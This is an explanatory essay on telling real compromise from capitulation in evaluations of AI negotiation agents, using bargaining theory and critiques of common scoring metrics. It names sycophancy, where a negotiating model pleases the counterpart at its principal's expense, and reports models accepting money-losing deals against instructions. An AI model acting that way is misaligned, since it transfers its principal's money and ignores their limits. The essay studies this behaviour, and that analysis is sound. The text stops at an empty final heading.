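# Telling genuine resolution from capitulation in evaluations of AI negotiators

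## When is a concession a compromise, and when is it a surrender?

In a negotiation, parties with conflicting interests communicate to find terms they can both accept. People often have someone else negotiate for them, such as a lawyer or a union official, and they have begun to use AI for this too. An AI negotiator runs on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, and it exchanges offers and messages with a person or another program. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement, contracting and sales among the uses. The person or organisation an agent represents is its principal, and the party on the other side is the counterpart.

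Getting a deal doesn't show that an AI negotiator has served its principal. Any agent can close every negotiation by agreeing to everything, and its principal would be better off without it. The principal wants a resolution, which is an agreement that each party has reason to prefer to no deal and that the two sides reached by exchange or by good reasons. Capitulation is giving up the principal's interests without compensation, new information or the principal's consent. Both can end in the same contract at the same price, so telling them apart requires a few concepts, most of which predate language models by decades.

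### Limits, and the room between them

Suppose a company will pay up to $100,000 for a machine, and the machine's owner will take no less than $60,000. These are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each should accept before no deal becomes the better choice. They depend on what else each party could do. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, argues that an acceptable deal should be worth at least as much as the course of action that would follow a "no", which might be buying elsewhere, going to court or continuing the talks. If the company can get an equally good machine from another dealer for $100,000, then that is its limit.

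The bargaining zone is the range of terms that both parties prefer to no deal, here the prices between 60 and 100. A party's surplus is its gain over no deal, which is 100 minus the price for the buyer and the price minus 60 for the seller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same two formulas to score language-model bargainers in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*.

At a price of 80, the buyer and the seller each gain 20. At 98, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 38. At 105, the buyer loses 5 and the seller gains 45. The joint surplus is 40 in all three deals, because the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller. The buyer's surplus share, the fraction of the joint surplus that it obtains, is a half at 80, a twentieth at 98, and negative at 105. Someone who recorded only whether the two sides agreed, or only the joint surplus, could not tell the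 three deals apart.

The zone can also be empty. If the seller's limit were 110 instead of 60, any price would leave the two parties a combined 10 worse off. At 105, for example, each would lose 5. A deal at any of these prices would be a false agreement, one made even though no terms suit both sides. Rowe observes in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, that a negative bargaining range produces no settlement unless somebody's reservation point changes. The right result is then an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal.

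People get this wrong too, even in simple cases. Howard Raiffa, who taught negotiation at Harvard Business School, described a classroom exercise in a lecture that Bendahmane and McDonald (1984) printed in *International Negotiation*. In the exercise, a halfway house for about 20 young people is selling its building to a developer. Raiffa told the sellers in confidence not to settle for less than $300,000, and told the buyers not to go above $550,000. Price was the only issue, and nobody had a deadline. Pairs with identical instructions settled at $325,000, $400,000 and $500,000. Some sellers even settled for $275,000, below their limit. Raiffa's explanation was that some people will misread instructions, however clear they are. An agent can therefore give away its principal's position because it misunderstood its instructions, without any wish to please anyone.

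### How much should the buyer expect?

Between 60 and 100, is there a price that the buyer's agent ought to get? The classic answer comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He measured each party's gain from a zero point at no deal, and set three conditions on the solution:

1. No other available deal is better for both parties.
2. If the situation is symmetrical, the parties gain equally.
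3. If the parties would pick a certain deal out of a large set, they still pick it when some of the other options disappear.

He also treated each party's scale of utility (a number for how much it values an outcome) as arbitrary, so doubling all of one party's numbers makes no difference. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains then qualifies. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this deal sits at (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1) would give a larger product. The set of deals therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. The first two conditions pick (1, 1) from that square, and the third implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original set.

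For the machine, the product of the buyer's and seller's gains is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60), where *p* is the price. The product is highest at a price of 80, where it is 400, and is only 76 at a price of 98. When gains are measured in money, the Nash bargaining solution is an equal split.

The equal split of 80 is a useful reference point for the buyer's agent, but the theory doesn't support calling it the correct price or treating anything above it as surrender. Nash assumed highly rational parties who are equally skilled and fully informed of each other's preferences. Real negotiators rarely know the other side's limit, and a buyer who pays 85 may just have met a better bargainer. Nash's conditions also aren't the only reasonable ones. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms singles out a different unique solution.

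Equal gains also mean little when no money is involved. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the trade that maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gains 5. We can't tell from these numbers whether Jack did badly, because the two scales are arbitrary and Bill's 12 can't be compared with Jack's 5. Counting items doesn't help either, since Bill gives up four of his five goods and still does very well.

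### Paying for a concession with another issue

The barter works because the two men value the same objects differently. The machine sale can work that way too. Suppose fast delivery is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10.

| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, ordinary delivery | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 95, ordinary delivery | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 95, fast delivery | 35 | 25 | 60 |
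| 100, fast delivery | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A concession is a change that makes an offer worse for the party making it. A buyer who raises an offer from 80 to 95 concedes 15. If the seller provides fast delivery in return, the buyer's gain rises from 20 to 35, and the seller is also better off. If the buyer gets nothing in return, the buyer's gain falls to 5. The price concession is the same in both cases, but only the first is a compensated concession, which gives ground on one issue for a gain on another.

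The table also illustrates Pareto-efficient deals, which can't be improved for one party without making them worse for the other. When price is the only issue, every price between 60 and 100 is Pareto-efficient, including 98, so efficiency is no evidence that an agent stood up for its principal. Once fast delivery is possible, 80 with ordinary delivery is no longer efficient, because 95 with fast delivery is better for both parties. An agent that held out for 80 and never asked about delivery missed that better deal, though it didn't surrender anything.

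Psychologists call deals that create value in this way integrative agreements. In the review *Negotiating Deals and Settling Conflict Can Create Value for Both Sides*, De Dreu (2014) describes the main technique, logrolling, which he credits to a 1975 paper by Pruitt and Lewis. Negotiators who logroll make larger concessions on the issues that matter less to them and stay firm on those that matter most. This is hard because negotiators tend to assume that the other side wants the same things they do, and so treat every gain for the other side as a loss for themselves. Raiffa's students made this assumption in a mock contract dispute between a city and its police. When one pair reported a contract that was better for both the city and the police than another pair's, the class at first thought there must be a mistake.

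Accommodating negotiators may miss such deals. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) pooled 28 studies comparing negotiators who cared about the other side's outcome with negotiators who cared only about their own. The considerate negotiators solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes, but only where their resistance to yielding was high or the studies left it unknown. The machine sale suggests why the advantage disappeared when resistance was low. An agent that accepts 95 straight away has no reason to bring up delivery, so the seller never offers fast delivery, which it could have provided for 10. The buyer ends up with 5 instead of 35, and the joint surplus is 40 instead of 60. The seller gets 35, but both sides would have done better at a price of 110 with fast delivery, which would have given the seller 40 and the buyer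 20.

Cosentino and colleagues built this distinction into a test of language models. Their agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale. At each turn, the researchers measure how far an offer moved towards what the agent believed the counterpart wanted and, separately, whether the agent gained on its own priorities. They argue that outcome scores alone cannot show whether an agent used its knowledge of the counterpart strategically or was just generally accommodating.

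### Three forms of capitulation

The plainest form of surrender is to breach the principal's limit. If the buyer's agent has a limit of 100 and pays 105 for the machine with ordinary delivery, the company would have done better to walk away. This is easy to detect if someone recorded the limit properly. Paying 105 for the machine *with fast delivery* leaves the buyer 25 better off, because the machine is then worth 130 to it. The agent may accept that offer if the limit of 100 was the machine's value with ordinary delivery, but not if it was all the cash the company had.

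An agent can also stay within its limit and concede for nothing. Suppose it could buy at 80, but the seller grumbles and it agrees to 95 with ordinary delivery. The company still gains 5 and has no formal complaint, but the agent has given away 15. A concession can be part of an exchange even if it wins nothing on another issue, because parties usually open with demands they don't expect to get and then move towards each other. In Raiffa's illustration, the seller comes down from $650,000 to $500,000 while the buyer goes up from $200,000 to $275,000, each responding to the other's moves. A run of concessions from one side is suspicious when the other side doesn't move, but it doesn't prove capitulation, since the side that conceded may have opened with an absurd demand.

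The easiest surrender to miss is dropping a demand the principal made. Suppose the company told its agent to get fast delivery. The agent mentions it once, the seller replies that the drivers are busy, and the two settle on 80 with ordinary delivery. On price alone this is a model outcome, since 80 is exactly the equal split and the agent made no price concession. But the agent gave up something worth 30 to the company that the seller could have supplied for 10. If the agent never raises delivery at all, the record strictly speaking contains no concession, because no offer got worse. Giving up fast delivery for a discount of 35 would be an ordinary trade, as long as the company really values delivery at 30 and did not make it a condition. If the company needs the machine by Friday or not at all, delivery is part of the agent's limit, and dropping it breaches that limit.

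### Cases that look like surrender

Legitimate concessions can resemble each of these forms. An agent may move because it has learned something. Suppose the seller shows that the machine includes a part, previously unknown to the buyer, that is worth 15 to the buyer. The buyer's limit rises from 100 to 115, and a price of 95 now leaves it with the same gain of 20 that it had at 80. Sebenius stresses that alternatives shift during a negotiation, for instance when a judge rules on a motion during settlement talks, and that negotiators should keep revising their estimates. An agent that never moved would be failing to do this. The test is whether the agent received a reason to move or only pressure, such as a demand repeated more loudly, which adds no information about what the machine is worth.

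A buyer may also pay 95 because it has little bargaining power. Suppose another customer has offered the seller 94. The seller's limit is then 94, the bargaining zone runs from 94 to 100, and the joint surplus is 6. A buyer who pays 95 keeps 5 of those 6, which is an excellent result. When the seller's limit was 60, a buyer who paid 95 conceded too much, keeping only 5 of a surplus of 40. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to know what the seller would otherwise have done, as well as the price and the buyer's limit.

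In a harder case, the seller falsely claims to have an offer of 94. An agent that pays 95 instead of 80 has lost 15, but it may have acted sensibly given what it could find out. It seems fairer to judge the agent by whether it had reason to believe the claim and whether it tried to check it than by what the experimenter knows. A principal may well want to replace a gullible agent, but correcting gullibility takes different changes from correcting a tendency to capitulate.

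A principal may also want to be generous, as when a company prefers to pay a struggling supplier more than it has to. David Newsom, a former US under-secretary of state who spoke at the same conference as Raiffa, asked whether a dramatic victory, or the humiliation of the other side, is always in a country's interest. But a little goodwill does not justify a large concession. Suppose the buyer counts every unit that the seller gains as worth half a unit of its own. At 80 its total is 20 plus 10, or 30. At 95 with ordinary delivery it is 5 plus 17.5, or 22.5, so the buyer still prefers 80. By this count, the principal would want the higher price only if it cared more about the seller's money than about its own. It might have other motives, such as the hope of future business, but the agent needs some sign of them from the principal and cannot assume them just because the conversation would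 go more smoothly.

### Whose money is it?

When people negotiate for themselves, giving in often has some justification. Someone who hates haggling and pays 98 for a machine they could have had for 80 has spent 18 to get out of an unpleasant conversation. That may be a poor purchase, but they are entitled to make it because both the money and the relief are theirs. An agent that does the same spends its principal's 18, and the principal, who was not in the conversation, gets no relief when it ends.

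Newsom described diplomats negotiating while the people they represent read their telegrams for signs that they are weakening and should be recalled. De Dreu lists accountability to constituents, ambitious goals and good outside alternatives among the things that make negotiators care more about their own side's outcome, but he warns that pressure from constituents can also block deals that would have helped everyone. A language model has no post to lose, so any firmness it has must come from its training, its instructions or the system around it.

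A more specific worry about language models is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please whoever they are talking to at the expense of accuracy or their task. It may arise because training rewards answers that people like. In an ordinary chat, sycophancy makes answers less accurate, but the model is at least talking to the person it is supposed to help. In a negotiation, the model is talking to the counterpart, so its habit of pleasing the other speaker transfers the principal's money to the opposing side.

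Capitulation happens in a particular negotiation, whether or not the negotiator has a sycophantic disposition. According to Raiffa, the students who sold the halfway house for $275,000 had simply misunderstood their instructions. They lost nothing themselves, but in the case they were acting out, some 20 young people would have been $25,000 short of the least they could accept.

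## What do the usual scores reward?

Suppose two agents each negotiate 100 purchases of the machine, which is always worth 100 to their company. In 80 of the negotiations the seller's limit is 60. In the other 20 it is 110, so there is no bargaining zone. The yielding agent closes all 100. It pays 96 when there is a zone, gaining the company 4, and 110 when there is none, losing it 10. The company gains 320 and loses 200, for a mean gain of 1.2 per negotiation. The firm agent closes 70 of the 80 feasible purchases at a price of 80, gaining 20 on each, and walks away from the other 30 negotiations, for a mean gain of 14.

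The agreement rate is 100% for the yielding agent and 70% for the firm one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The order would still be wrong if the firm agent reached far fewer agreements, because seven purchases at 80 earn the company more than the yielding agent's hundred purchases.

The yielding agent loses most by paying 96 for machines that the firm agent gets for 80, and all of those deals are within the company's limit. The false agreements are its most obvious fault, but blocking all 20 would only raise its mean from 1.2 to 3.2.

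Here is how the two agents do on the scores that researchers commonly use:

| Score | How to compute it | Yielding agent | Firm agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | deals ÷ negotiations | 100% | 70% |
| Joint surplus | both parties' gains ÷ the most they could have gained | 94% | 88% |
| Surplus share | own gain ÷ joint gain, in closed deals with a zone | 10% | 50% |
| Gain per closed deal | own gains ÷ deals | 1.2 | 20 |
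| Distance to the Nash solution | gap between the price and 80, in closed deals with a zone | 16 | 0 |
| Win rate | deals with the larger gain ÷ deals that aren't ties | 0% | undefined (70 ties) |
| Both parties satisfied | deals that respect both limits ÷ negotiations | 80% | 70% |
| Gain per negotiation | own gains ÷ negotiations | 1.2 | 14 |

The yielding agent does better on three of the eight scores. (Acceptance and cooperation rates in economic games, and the satisfaction ratings people give their agents, have problems of their own.) A simple way to check any of these scores is to calculate it for an agent that always accepts the counterpart's first offer. Such an agent needs no skill, so if it does well, a high score isn't evidence that an agent served its principal.

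### Counting deals

The always-yes agent gets the highest possible agreement rate because it closes every deal. Less extreme agents can also raise their rate by conceding more of their principal's money. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) simulates a freight broker that haggles with carriers over the price of hauling a load. The broker used each of five rule-based strategies on 21,000 loads, with up to ten rounds per load and five types of carrier. The strategy that conceded fastest closed the most loads (72.3%) but saved the least on the loads it closed, 64% of the distance between the broker's ceiling and floor. A strategy that held back its concessions closed 66.0% and saved 72%.

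In a later experiment, language models played the carriers. The cooperative carrier opened 30% of the way up the broker's price range, and the other four aimed to open at 60, 70, 90 and 95%. A broker that accepted all of these openings would close every load and save 31% on average. The formula-driven broker that Nguyen and colleagues ran against these carriers closed 75.8% of loads and saved 71% on them, or 54% over all loads if a lost load counts as zero savings.

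A score of zero may be too generous for a lost load. In the same study, the prompt for a language-model broker included the advice that losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate. If a principal has told its agent this, conceding to close a deal is part of the agent's job. But subtracting a set price for each lost load would make more sense than counting deals, because a count treats a load saved at a small premium the same as one the broker overpaid for by hundreds of dollars.

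A high agreement rate is also to be expected when every negotiation has a bargaining zone, as in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). In that paper, a buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity and payment in a supply contract, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. In the main experiment, nine models each played both sides in 240 negotiations, and 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations ended in agreement. Perfectly rational players would have agreed in all of them, so the models look nearly flawless on this measure.

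However, 138 of the contracts (6.5%) lost money for one of the parties, even though both agents had instructions to reject such contracts. Only 24 negotiations ended without a deal. The rate of money-losing contracts was 19.2% for the weakest tier of models, 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the flagships. Two older models that don't reason before answering produced nearly all of the money-losing contracts, and GPT-4o-mini alone had a rate of 36.2%.

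It may be wrong to call these 138 contracts capitulation. Liang and Xu trace 109 of them to buyers who overestimated their revenue and the other 29 to sellers who miscalculated their costs. The buyer's calculation is harder because it has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. The principal loses the same amount whether its agent miscalculates or gives in, but better arithmetic would fix only the miscalculation.

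### Adding up both sides' gains

Joint surplus looks like a more serious measure because it is in money. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, used it for a simple sale between two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the buyer values the item at *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and they trade at price *p*, the joint surplus is (*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c*, so the price cancels out. To score a set of negotiations, they divide the total joint surplus by the maximum possible, which comes from trading only when *v* exceeds *c*. Without knowing each other's limits, their agents traded about 92% of the time, above the upper bound of roughly 74% that theorists had derived in related models.

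In one of their sample conversations, the buyer's limit is $1,100, the seller's limit is $1,000, and the seller opens at $2,000. A buyer that always says yes would pay that and lose $900, while the seller would gain $1,000. The joint surplus would be $100, which is the maximum, so the negotiation would get a perfect score.

False agreements lower the joint surplus, but often by less than missed deals do. In the 100 purchases, the yielding agent's 20 false agreements reduce it by 200, while the ten feasible deals that the firm agent misses would have added 400. The same was true in the supply-chain experiment, where the models achieved 95.4% of the possible joint surplus. In Liang and Xu's breakdown of the shortfall, the 24 failed negotiations account for 1.11 percentage points. The 138 money-losing contracts account for only 0.56, because most of what one side lost in them went to the other.

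Joint surplus is more informative when the parties negotiate several issues at once and have to find the trades that create value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from business-school negotiation courses. In one case, a job offer with several terms, 23 pairs of MBA students achieved a mean joint surplus of 0.874 on a normalised scale. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 0.800. An always-yes agent proposes no trades, so its result would depend entirely on how good the other side's first offer was for both parties. The score can therefore help expose agents that settle too early. It still doesn't measure how the parties divided the surplus, and one copy of GPT-5 might have made all the sacrifices while the other took all the gains.

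### Dividing the gain

Surplus share measures how much of the gain from a deal each side gets. If the buyer's limit is *b*, the seller's is *s* and the agreed price is *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). A buyer that accepts every offer gets a share of zero from a seller that opens at exactly the buyer's limit, and a negative share from one that opens higher.

The formula gives a misleading result when there is no bargaining zone. The yielding agent loses 10 in each of its false agreements while the seller breaks even, so the joint surplus is −10 and the agent's share is −10/−10, or 100%. Researchers therefore calculate the share only where a zone exists, and need a separate measure for cases without one.

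A recent Yale study does both. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on December 5 that an analysis of five leading models had given some of the clearest answers yet about which AI system comes out ahead in bargaining. The report doesn't name the winner or the paper, but the university and the numbers match *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's tournament, every model plays both buyer and seller against every model, and some scenarios have no bargaining zone.

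They measure winning in three ways: whether an agent ever accepts a price beyond its limit, its share of the surplus, and its deal rate. Their formal definition of utility assigns minus infinity to a deal beyond the limit, so no number of good deals can make up for it. An agent that always says yes would have a perfect deal rate but fail the first test as soon as a counterpart opened beyond its limit. Agents make and accept offers through a formal channel, separate from the conversation, so nobody has to guess whether a price mentioned in passing was binding.

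The model with the highest surplus share also had the highest deal rate. It opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually to close. A cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest share as a buyer and also closed the fewest deals. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agreement rates reward softness, and the freight simulation showed the opposite. One possible reason is that most of the rule-based freight carriers follow a fixed schedule of prices whatever the broker does, so a generous broker reaches their price sooner, whereas a language model may take an early concession as a sign that more will follow. Making large concessions early also doesn't guarantee a deal, as accepting every offer would.

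Bergemann and colleagues also found that training could raise one score while lowering the other. They first trained two small open models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' surplus share but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then restored the deal rate but reduced the gains in surplus share. They blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a deal beyond the model's limit.

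Surplus share also depends on the opponent. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played both sides of the supply contract, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. At least part of that result came from weak selling, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. A test in which a model only plays itself can't distinguish a strong buyer from a weak seller. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing different models and ranking them by the difference between the two sides' shares. Because shares mean nothing without a bargaining zone, they first ran a case that had none and kept only the models that reliably walked away.

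### Leaving out the failures

Many studies average an agent's gains over closed deals only, which favors stubborn agents. It doesn't affect the score of an agent that always says yes, because all its negotiations end in deals. Suppose a third agent holds out for a price of 65 and gets it in just ten of the 100 purchases. It gains 35 per closed deal, compared with the firm agent's 20, but only 3.5 per negotiation, a quarter of what the firm agent earns.

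Researchers ran into this before large language models existed. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued them differently. They reported the average score for all dialogues and for only those that ended in agreement. Their hardest bargainer got excellent terms from the people who made a deal with it, but so many didn't that its overall average was no better than that of a much softer model. The game is of limited use for studying surrender, though, because it can't produce a false agreement. Players who don't agree get nothing and no item has a negative value, so even the worst division is no worse than an impasse.

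The freight results show how much of an apparent advantage can come from leaving out failures. One carrier, the Hardliner, barely moves from its opening price. The broker strategy that held back its concessions never closed a deal with it. The fastest conceder closed 10.8% of those loads, saving 41% on them. These difficult deals pulled down its average savings, while the other strategy's failures didn't affect its average. If a lost load counts as zero savings, the gap between the two strategies shrinks from 9 percentage points to less than 2.

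Including the loads that didn't close changes the comparison between a language model and the researchers' own formula even more. On closed loads, the formula saved 69% of the range and the language model 64%, a statistically significant difference. But the language model closed 69.6% of loads, while the formula closed 64.4%. Over all loads, each saved about 45% of the range, so whether the formula is the better bargainer depends on what a lost load costs.

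Excluding bad deals can also make agents that surrender look better. Liang and Xu analysed how the parties divided the surplus in the 1,998 contracts that were profitable for both. They left out the other 138 because a share has no clear meaning when one side loses money. They are right about that, and they report the excluded contracts elsewhere, but someone who reads only the average shares will miss the worst deals.

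### Measuring from the middle

For a sale with one price, the Nash solution is the midpoint between the two limits. Deng and colleagues therefore measure the deviation (*p* − *m*)/(*v* − *c*), where *m* is the midpoint. It is −0.5 at the seller's limit and +0.5 at the buyer's. Their agents missed the midpoint by about 8.7% of the bargaining zone. The always-yes buyer who paid $2,000 would score 9.5, so unlike joint surplus, this measure clearly shows how bad the deal was for the buyer.

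A distance, however, counts favorable and unfavorable deviations the same. Prices of 70 and 90 for the machine are equally far from 80, but the company would much rather pay 70. Keeping the sign solves this for a single deal, but signed deviations can cancel out when averaged. An agent that pays 60 half the time and 100 the other half has a mean deviation of zero.

The midpoint may also be the wrong target. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, the parties take turns making offers and delay costs them money, so the more patient side, which loses less by waiting, gets more. Liang and Xu told their agents how patient each side was. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the theoretical benchmark gives the buyer 13% of the surplus, but the AI buyers got 40%. With the roles reversed, the benchmark is 91% and the buyers got 71%. All nine AI models reached outcomes closer to an even split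 than the benchmark. An agent that gets half the surplus for a patient buyer scores perfectly on distance to the midpoint, although the buyer had the bargaining power to get much more.

Another problem with the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains, is that it can score a harmful deal above no deal. In a false agreement at 105, each side loses 5. The product of −5 and −5 is 25, while walking away scores 0. Nash's theory avoids this by considering only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal, but a script that just multiplies the two numbers would not exclude the false agreement.

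### Winning

Another common score treats negotiation as a contest. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built a platform called NegotiationArena and used it to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-2.1 and Claude-2. The models played three games, in which they traded resources, split $100 or haggled over the price of an object. Each ordered pair of models played each game 60 times. An agent wins if it ends up with more than its opponent, and its win rate is its wins divided by the number of negotiations that don't end in a tie.

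They also reported the average payoff, which sometimes ranks the models differently. In the resource game, GPT-4 moving second beat Claude-2.1 in 76% of the decisive games. When the models swapped places, Claude-2.1 won 72%, but its average payoff was 2.45, compared with GPT-4's 1.38 in the same position. GPT-4 often gave away a lot of a plentiful resource for a little of a scarce one, for instance ten units for three, although its goal was to maximise the total. A few trades like that hardly affect a win rate, because a loss by seven counts the same as a loss by one.

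An agent that always says yes would have a very low win rate against opponents who open by demanding more than half, but win rate also penalises accepting worthwhile deals. In the money game, two players divide $100 and get nothing if they don't agree. A player who accepts $40 records a loss, while one who refuses it and ends up with nothing records a tie, which is excluded from the win rate. A player can therefore protect its win rate by refusing every deal that gives the opponent more, but this serves a principal badly if they would have liked the $40. Claude-2, moving first, won 97% of its decisive games against GPT-3.5 but averaged less than $50 because so many games ended with nobody getting anything.

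The haggling game is better for detecting softness because the researchers fixed both limits, 40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 as a buyer paid an average of only 41, leaving the sellers with 1 of the 20 units of surplus. This is partly because GPT-3.5, in 20% of its games, seems to have understood its goal as selling the object *for 40*, which was its production cost. In Deng and colleagues' early runs, agents also sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target, until the researchers added repeated warnings to the prompt. A negotiator can therefore get a poor share of the surplus by misreading its limit, as some of Raiffa's students did, without any pressure from the other side.

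### Counting satisfied parties

With more than two parties, researchers often count how many of them a deal satisfies. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each party has a minimum threshold and a private table of points for the possible outcomes, up to a total of 100. After 24 rounds, the leading party proposes a final deal. The main score counts this deal as a success if at least five of the six parties reach their thresholds, including two that hold vetoes. A stricter score requires all six, and a looser one requires only that the leading party proposed, at some point, a deal that would have satisfied five.

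The evaluators calculate each party's satisfaction from its points, so a party can't make a bad deal count by saying that it is happy. This improves on the agreement rate, but the main score still allows one party to lose. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a version about a sports facility, 21 of the 720 possible deals satisfy at least five parties, including the veto holders, and only three satisfy all six. The other 18 each leave one party below its threshold. If an always-yes agent represents that party, the group can succeed every time even though the agent's principal would have been better off with no deal.

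Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations for each method they tested, with GPT-4.1 in all six roles. In the original set-up, the strict score, which they call the full agreement rate, was 37%, and the main score, the partial agreement rate, was 76%. So 39% of the negotiations counted as successes even though they left somebody below their threshold. In 97% of the negotiations, someone proposed an acceptable deal at some point, which the paper calls the latent agreement rate. About a fifth of the negotiations therefore ended without an acceptable deal even though someone had proposed one.

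They then had every agent keep explicit estimates of what the others wanted and update them from the others' offers and messages. Full agreement rose to 62% and partial agreement to 89%, but latent agreement barely changed, so someone who saw only the latent rate would conclude that the method did nothing. The method also cut deals that sacrificed one party from 39% to 27% of negotiations.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the original experiments on more models and checked the code. They found that the evaluation script lowered the leading party's threshold by ten points, so some deals counted as acceptable to the leader when they weren't. Under the default instructions, agents are also supposed to be cooperative and prioritise reaching a deal. An agent that gives up its principal's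 points may therefore just be doing what the experimenter asked, which makes it hard to attribute the concession to the model.

The "wrong deals" score, used in both the original study and the reproduction, comes closer than the others to detecting surrender. It is the fraction of proposals that fall below the proposing party's own threshold. If an always-yes agent simply repeats the last proposal it heard, the score counts that proposal as wrong whenever it falls below the agent's threshold. The score misses an agent that makes sensible proposals but then accepts someone else's terrible one. It also misses an agent with a threshold of 50 that settles for 51 when it could have had 90.

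Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added three measures of welfare: the sum of all parties' points, their product, and the points of the worst-off party. They chose the last one to reveal whether the group was ignoring somebody, but it can point to the wrong party because it uses raw points. If one party gets 35 points with a threshold of 30 and another gets 55 with a threshold of 60, the measure picks out the first, even though only the second has a deal not worth taking. Subtracting each party's threshold from its points first would fix this. The researchers conclude more broadly that the benchmark doesn't support a clear ranking of models, because their relative performance changes from game to game.

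### Following the money for a year

All of these scores measure a single negotiation. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model run up to four online shops for a simulated year. The model starts with 100,000 yuan, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and handles returns, and its main score is its total assets at the end of the year. Fixed rules, adapted from the price-bargaining test TERMS-Bench, decide which prices the suppliers offer and accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. About a quarter of the suppliers become fraudulent. An always-yes buyer would accept their offers too, and every bad purchase would reduce its final assets.

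This is close to what a principal wants from an agent, but it mixes negotiation with everything else that makes a shop profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, ending with a mean of 1,431,425 yuan, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet ranked near the middle on assets. A model can evidently overpay its suppliers and make up for it by selling well. Fan and colleagues therefore score negotiation separately, as one of six dimensions alongside total assets. They also examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, which give a buyer ample opportunity to learn how low the price can go. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the model pushed prices down as the year went on.

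## What do economic games show about giving in?

In a simulated shop, good sales can make up for weak bargaining. Economic games avoid this problem because they have few moves and fixed payoffs, so researchers can calculate how much a player loses by each choice. Economists developed these games to study people, and AI researchers now run them on language models. The usual scores are acceptance and cooperation rates, but neither shows whether a player gave in, because the same move can be sensible in one game and a surrender in another.

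### Accepting an ultimatum

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. When they play only once, a responder who just wants money should accept any positive offer, because even $1 is better than nothing. An agent that accepts every such offer has earned its principal as much as it could, so a high acceptance rate is no evidence of capitulation. People often reject low offers they consider unfair. A model that does the same behaves more like a person, but rejecting those offers costs its principal money.

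It's also hard to tell whether a proposer is too generous. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum. People offer about 40% on average. A generous offer can earn the proposer more than a low one. If the sum is $10 and responders accept $1 half the time and $4 every time, offering $1 earns the proposer an average of $4.50 and offering $4 earns $6.

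A more informative measure is the smallest offer that a responder accepts. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model for this number directly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) instead presents models with a fixed schedule of offers to find where they start accepting. It also includes a version in which a responder who rejects the offer gets a guaranteed 40 points. This gives the responder a reservation value of 40, so accepting less leaves it worse off than rejecting.

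Only one of the twelve models set its threshold where the alternative required. Two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. One of those three accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points instead of the guaranteed 40 in all 540 games that posed this choice. Accepting every offer looks rational in the ordinary game. The fixed schedule put no pressure on the model, so it probably ignored its alternative rather than yielding, but a principal would lose 30 points each time either way.

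Acceptance rates can also differ when earnings are almost the same. In one experiment in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the acceptance rate was 92% in English and 84% in Hindi, but the responders' average payoffs were 37.1 and 37.6.

### Five chances to say no

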